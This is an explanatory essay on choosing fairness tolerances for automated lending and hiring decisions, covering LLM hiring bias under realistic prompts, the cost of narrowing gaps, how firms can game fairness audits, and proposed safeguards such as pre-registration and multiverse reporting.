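Language models make a yearly audit harder to rely on, because an employer can change how the tool behaves by rewording its instructions. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) gave several commercial and open models CVs that differed only in the candidate's apparent race or sex. With bare instructions, adding a sentence that warned against bias removed most of the difference in interview rates. When the researchers added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its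 culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points despite the warning, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

The CVs were otherwise identical, so no explanatory attribute can account for these gaps. An auditor who tested the same models with the bare instructions could have reported ratios close to 1, and the employer could have published them in good faith. The researchers had more success when they altered the models' internal representations of race and sex, which kept the gap below 2.5 points in every setting they tried.

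### Binding limits, negotiated criteria and disclosure

The three arrangements concern different decisions, so their results are not a controlled comparison. Meta's handling of the hair advertisement comes closest, and there the housing label had a far larger effect than the labels the company had added voluntarily. A binding limit can evidently get a large company to change within a year, but only the quantity limited by the order improved. Cost and the number of people reached, which had no limits, both got worse.

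Upstart's monitor could examine the model and look for a better one, but it had no power to impose anything, and Upstart could decline the alternative without breaking its agreement. If the parties had agreed at the start on an acceptable loss of accuracy, the search might have ended with a new model instead of a disagreement. Meta's reviewer never had the task of looking for a better method, and outside researchers with $20 budgets showed that there was a cheaper way to balance an audience.

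Disclosure has achieved the least so far, partly because of the incentives. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, while one that publishes nothing risks a fine that starts at $500, from a department that has seldom checked for violations. Employers with poor ratios therefore have the most reason to decide that the law does not apply to them, so the published ratios are probably better than those of the tools in use as a whole.

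## Who should choose the tolerance, and on what grounds?

Lawmakers, developers, judges and the people affected by a decision could each choose the tolerance, and some people hold that only zero is acceptable. The choice determines how much accuracy or profit a decision-maker must give up to narrow the gap between groups. Once developers know the tolerance, they can often meet it by changing how they measure the gap instead of improving the classifier.

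### Zero

The case for a tolerance of zero is that the law forbids discrimination in any amount. If a gap between men and women comes entirely from unfair treatment, a tolerance of 5 percentage points lets an employer with 1,000 female applicants treat 50 of them unfairly, and fair treatment of the other 950 does not help those 50.

The argument is weaker when part of the gap has a legitimate explanation, as at the university where most women apply for medicine. A target of zero can also harm the people it is meant to help. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) studied linear classifiers trained with Zafar and colleagues' covariance limit. They proved that tightening a limit that already constrains the classifier always makes the learner worse off, and can leave both groups with fewer favourable predictions. For example, a lender that approves 50% of one group and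 40% of the other could close the gap by approving 35% of each. Such a choice violates what economists call the Pareto principle, under which a planner should not prefer an outcome that is worse for everyone.

Someone who defends a tolerance of zero can reply that the lender should have to make about as many loans as before, as Kamiran and Calders assume, so that the two groups' approval rates can't both fall. But each loan the disadvantaged group gains is then lost by someone in the favoured group, who may also have a claim to it.

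### A number fixed by law

Ruggieri and colleagues describe their limit α as the boundary between lawful and unlawful discrimination, which suggests that one value applies to everybody, although in their examples the analyst sets it. Setting the limit in law would have clear advantages, because lawmakers answer to voters, firms would know in advance what they had to achieve, and no firm could undercut its competitors by tolerating a larger gap.

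The same tolerance α can be strict in one setting and have no effect in another. It limits the ratio of a group's rate of bad labels to the rate among everyone in the same context. If 40% of people in that context have a bad label, the ratio cannot exceed 2.5, because no group's rate can exceed 100%. A law that set α at 3 would then allow a bank to label every member of the group a bad risk.

The four-fifths rule can also fail one employer and pass another whose gap in hiring rates keeps far more Black applicants from getting a job. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2024) gives the example of an employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants, which fails, and one that hires 90% and 73%, which passes. Lawmakers could set different thresholds for different kinds of decision, but they would need a reason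 for each one.

### A point on the accuracy curve

A developer can train many classifiers, plot the accuracy of each against its gap, and choose a point on the curve. Removing the first few percentage points of the gap usually reduces accuracy the least, so the developer might stop where accuracy starts to fall steeply. This method uses knowledge that a legislature doesn't have about the particular decision.

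But the curve shows only how much accuracy is lost as the gap shrinks, not how much a smaller gap is worth. The developer is badly placed to judge that, because lower accuracy hurts the developer's employer while the gap hurts the applicants. The developer therefore has a reason to stop reducing the gap early.

Raghavan and Kim add that automation can make the choice less informed. Psychologists who design hiring tests traditionally compare several tests, weighing how well each predicts performance, how large a gap between groups it produces and what the job requires. A developer who gives a training algorithm a limit on that gap gets back one model and may know little about the alternatives. If the developer would rather avoid a model that relies heavily on where candidates studied, but hasn't managed to express this as a constraint, the algorithm may return one anyway.

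### A level negotiated with the people affected

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024), in *EARN Fairness*, tried out negotiation with 18 people who had no background in AI. They used a credit-rating model to explain eight measures of fairness to each participant, then asked which measures the participant preferred and how much unfairness would be acceptable. For differences between groups, the answers ranged from 0% to 30% and averaged 9.3%.

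The average is close to the customary limit of 10 points, but the participants disagreed widely. Judging by their answers, a limit of 10% would have satisfied nine of the 18 and a limit of 5% would have satisfied 15. Only a limit of zero would have satisfied everyone, because two people insisted on it. If everyone has to agree, the strictest participant can decide the result.

No participant ranked demographic parity first. Seven ranked conditional statistical parity first, more than chose any other criterion. It requires equal selection rates among people who are alike in legitimate respects such as employment and credit history, which is close to limiting the unexplained gap. Six people preferred counterfactual fairness, which requires a person's result to stay the same if only their sex, age or other sensitive attribute changes.

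The researchers then formed three teams with mixed preferences and asked each to agree on a measure. One team narrowed the options by majority vote and settled on conditional statistical parity, with counterfactual fairness as a second check for anyone who complained. Another team accepted only unanimous decisions. All its members kept their original preferences after hearing the others, and a vote failed too, so the team turned to a compromise that combined two measures. The teams negotiated only about measures, so the study does not show whether people could agree on a tolerance.

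Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) later asked 26 people, in *I think this is fair*, to set a separate tolerance for each attribute they wanted to protect. The participants also chose a fairness measure for each attribute, and again nobody chose demographic parity. They protected some attributes that the law does not, such as whether an applicant had given a telephone number. Those who chose equalised odds for foreign-worker status accepted an average deviation of 3.2%, and those who chose counterfactual fairness for age accepted an average of 6%. Most tolerances were below 6%, and participants accepted less unfairness when they expected more harm from it.

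These percentages are not tolerances on the selection-rate difference. Under counterfactual fairness, for instance, the limit applies to people whose result changes when their age does, not to the gap between the young and the old. The studies also asked people how much unfairness they would accept, but not how much accuracy or how many loans they would give up to avoid it. People might accept a larger gap if they saw what they would lose by reducing it. Ten of the 26 changed their priorities during the session, so first answers may not be very stable.

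Luo and colleagues acknowledge that face-to-face negotiation is hard to do with many people and can end in deadlock. Collecting preferences and adopting the most popular ones would be easier, but it would not protect anyone from prejudices that most people share. The majority could then outvote a minority on how much disadvantage that minority has to accept.

### Judgement in each case

Wachter and colleagues want judges to decide case by case, and Raghavan and Kim report that US courts consider both the size of a gap and its statistical significance without applying a fixed rule. Tang and colleagues write that the tolerable level depends on the legal, ethical or practical context, and their audit method lets the user set it. A judge can consider why a gap arose, how much is at stake and whether the employer had a better option, none of which a general number can take into account.

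Judges can review a tolerance, but somebody else has to set it first, because a developer trains the classifier before any judge sees the case, and a training algorithm that limits the gap needs a number. Without guidance, the developer will use some number, perhaps the software's default. Few rejected applicants go to court, so that number would in effect be the tolerance for most decisions.

### A tolerance sets a price

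Hu and Chen call ε a "tolerance parameter" and analyse its shadow price, which is how much the learner's result would improve if the limit were one unit looser.

Suppose the lender earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $9,000 on each default. It breaks even on an applicant with a 90% chance of repaying, so it approves everyone with a better chance than that. It lends to 600 of 1,000 applicants from the favoured group and 500 of 1,000 from the other, a gap of 10 percentage points.

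The lender can narrow the gap by one point by approving ten more people from the disadvantaged group. Suppose the first ten each have an 89% chance of repaying, the second ten 88%, and so on. The lender then expects to lose $100 on each of the first ten, $200 on each of the second ten, and so on.

| Tolerance | Extra loans | Cost of the last point removed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0 | none | $0 |
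| 8 points | 20 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| 5 points | 50 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| 2 points | 80 | $8,000 | $36,000 |
| 0 points | 100 | $10,000 | $55,000 |

With a tolerance of 5 points, the lender must pay $5,000 to remove the fifth point of the gap but not $6,000 to remove the sixth. Whoever chose the tolerance has decided, perhaps without noticing, that one more loan to the disadvantaged group is worth losing $500 but not $600. If the lender passed the total cost of $15,000 on to its 1,150 borrowers, each would pay about $13.

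The same tolerance can cost some lenders much more than others. At a second lender, where the chance of repaying falls by two percentage points with every ten people, the fifth point costs $10,000. To treat the lenders alike, a regulator could instead fix the price per point, as a training algorithm does with a penalty. At $5,500 a point, the first lender would stop narrowing the gap at 5 points and the second at 8.

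The cost also depends on how the lender narrows the gap. Suppose the last ten people it approved from the favoured group have a 91% chance of repaying, the ten before them 92%, and so on. The cheapest way to close the gap is to approve 50 more people from the other group and refuse 50 from the favoured group, which costs $30,000 instead of $55,000. A lender that only has to meet the tolerance will probably do this, so preventing it requires a separate rule.

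Hu and Chen also prove that any set of predictions is what a social planner would choose under some weighting of people's welfare. With the table's tolerance of 5 points, the lender approves applicants with an 85% chance of repaying in the disadvantaged group and refuses those with an 88% chance in the other. A planner who gave every applicant's loan the same weight would have no reason to do that. The tolerance gives extra weight to loans for the disadvantaged group, and the justification for that could be a legal duty, a history of exclusion, or evidence that the lender's model underestimates how many people in that group would repay.

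The developer is best placed to draw up such a table, since it has the data and the models, but it should not choose the row. A regulator is better placed to do that for each kind of decision, after hearing from lenders and the people they refuse. The courts could then review the choice. The dispute between Upstart and its monitor was in large part about this trade-off, and nobody had the authority to settle it.

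### When a test becomes a target

Raghavan and Kim argue that comparing selection rates is a reasonable way to review past decisions but a poor guide for building a model. A court judging an employer's decisions cannot find out how rejected applicants would have done in the job, so selection rates are often the best evidence available. A large gap in selection rates is also only the start of the legal inquiry.

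According to Raghavan and Kim, firms that build hiring models often test for differences between groups, remove the data columns that contribute to them, rebuild the model and repeat this until it passes. If the model passes the test that the firm expects a court to use, a rejected applicant may be unable to bring a case. Nobody then has to show that the model selects suitable people, and a model that chose applicants at random would also pass.

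Henry Chambers, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, calls this a "lose-lose situation" in which the model may still discriminate and may not help the employer hire better people.

Raghavan and Kim want to keep the comparison of selection rates. Unlike with tests based on error rates, biased labels cannot distort it, and it pressures firms to look for equally accurate models with smaller gaps. They object to relying on it alone during development, when the developer has the recorded outcomes and could test much more.

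### Passing without changing the classifier

Whether a model passes depends on the people used to test it, and the firm usually chooses them. Suppose a model accepts exactly the qualified applicants, who make up 60 of 100 people in one group and 40 of 100 in the other. The ratio of selection rates is 0.67. If the firm adds 50 qualified people from the second group to its test data, the model accepts 90 of 150, or 60%, and the ratio rises to 1, even though real applicants from that group have the same chance as before.

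A firm that wants to avoid a statistically significant gap can also test on fewer people. Even an honest firm has to guess who will apply. Raghavan and Kim point out that a model with equal selection rates in New York may have unequal rates in Atlanta.

Sometimes it isn't clear who counts as an applicant. Raghavan and Kim give the example of software that searches a jobs platform and recommends the ten best candidates to a recruiter, although nobody has applied. Suppose it recommends seven men and three women. If the pool is everyone on the platform, with 500 men and 500 women, the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.43. If the pool is everyone who works in the industry, with 350 men and 150 women, the ratio is 1.

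A firm can also choose which measure to use. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, compare this with p-hacking, in which scientists try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. They distinguish between trying different sensitive attributes on one measure and trying different measures on the same attributes. In one of their set-ups, 100 imaginary people each have 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes. A test with a 5% error rate should flag about 50 of these attributes by chance. A critic could report one of the 50, and a company could report any of the other 950.

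Meding and Hagendorff's main example of a dispute over measures is Compas. Journalists at ProPublica pointed to a higher rate of false alarms among Black defendants than among white defendants, while the developer, Northpointe, pointed to the similar accuracy of its scores in both groups. The case shows how two measures can support opposite conclusions, though Meding and Hagendorff do not accuse either side of choosing its measure in bad faith.

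A firm can get almost any result from the same measure. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023) trained 61,440 models to predict whether low-income Americans had public health insurance. The models differed in choices such as how to group ages and where to put the cut-off. The researchers evaluated each model in 28 ways, which differed in whether they compared all racial groups separately or merged the minorities into one group, whether they left out certain groups, and whether they used the whole test population or only part of it, such as Los Angeles.

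The score was the largest difference between groups in true or false positive rates, ranging from 0 for equal rates to 1. For 94.5% of the models, it varied by at least 0.9 across the 28 evaluations. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.64 in the original evaluation and 0 in another.

Some of this spread is probably due to chance, because the smallest racial group made up only about 0.01% of the training data. The study did not measure selection rates, but a firm that reports them has to make the same choices about groups and test populations, and it can exploit those choices in the same way.

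### How small gaps add up over several stages

Employers often select in stages, and the ratios between the two groups' pass rates multiply across stages. Suppose half of the favoured group passes each of three stages, compared with 42.5% of the other group.

| Stage | Favoured group | Other group | Ratio at this stage | Overall ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | | |
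| CV screening | 500 | 425 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Online test | 250 | 181 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Interview | 125 | 77 | 0.85 | 0.61 |

Each stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the process as a whole clearly fails it. To keep the overall ratio at 0.8, each stage would need a ratio of at least 0.93 in a process with three equal stages, or 0.96 in one with five. If different companies supply the CV software and the online test, each can truthfully report that its product passes.

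The selection-rate difference, by contrast, is 7.5 points at every stage but only 4.8 points overall, because so few people get a job. With a tolerance of 5 points, every stage would therefore fail, but the whole process would pass.

Later stages can change the ratio produced by an earlier one. In *Teal*, the promotion decisions more than reversed the gap left by the written test. A gap can also grow after a stage that seemed harmless. Raghavan and Kim describe a screening tool with a cut-off that lets equal shares of both groups through, although it ranks one group lower. If the interviewers see the rankings, they may reject more people from that group, and a test of the screening stage alone would not reveal this. A regulator should therefore apply a tolerance to each stage and to the whole process.

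### Safeguards

Meding and Hagendorff suggest adopting scientists' remedies for p-hacking. A firm would register its planned analysis with a neutral party before seeing any results, and publish the results whatever they were. If the plan names the measure, the tolerance and the pool of applicants, the firm can't change them later without others noticing. It could still run the analysis in private before registering, unless an independent auditor holds the test data. The case for registration in fairness audits also relies largely on the analogy with science, and Meding and Hagendorff consider the remedies for choosing a measure by its results to be at an early stage.

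They also suggest correcting for the number of tests. The simplest correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which makes a gap harder to show. This restrains a critic who is searching for a gap, but it helps a company that hopes to find none. In the company's case, the equivalence test that Huang and Hooker propose is the better safeguard.

Simson and colleagues propose reporting the results of every reasonable combination of choices, so that readers can see whether a good score depends on one convenient evaluation. The method need not take much computation, because analysing a random 1% of the 61,440 models identified the most influential choices almost as well as analysing all of them. The most influential choice was how the researchers split the data into training and test sets, which alone accounted for 37.5% of the variation in the score. However, the firm could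 leave inconvenient options off the list.

Publishing the whole curve of accuracy against the gap also helps, because it shows readers how much accuracy is lost at the chosen tolerance and how much would be lost at a stricter one. From a single point on the curve, they cannot tell whether the developer stopped because reducing the gap further would have greatly lowered accuracy or because the model already met the tolerance.

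The evidence is stronger for searching among many models for a less discriminatory one. Simson and colleagues found that most models had similar predictive performance but very different fairness scores, and that performance and fairness were only weakly correlated (0.15). A developer who trains a single model may therefore accept an avoidable gap between groups. The developer still has to test the chosen model again on new people, and the firm has to set the acceptable loss of accuracy before the search begins.

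Before a model goes into use, Raghavan and Kim would also have an audit measure how well the model predicts overall, how well it predicts within each group, and whether the same score means the same outcome in each group. The first measurement would reveal a model that selects at random. All three depend on the recorded labels, so there is reason to keep comparing selection rates too.

They also want firms to document and disclose the choices they make in an audit, and insist that passing one should not protect a firm from later lawsuits. If it did, firms would have a strong incentive to assemble test data that let them pass, and courts could no longer check the result against what happened to real applicants.
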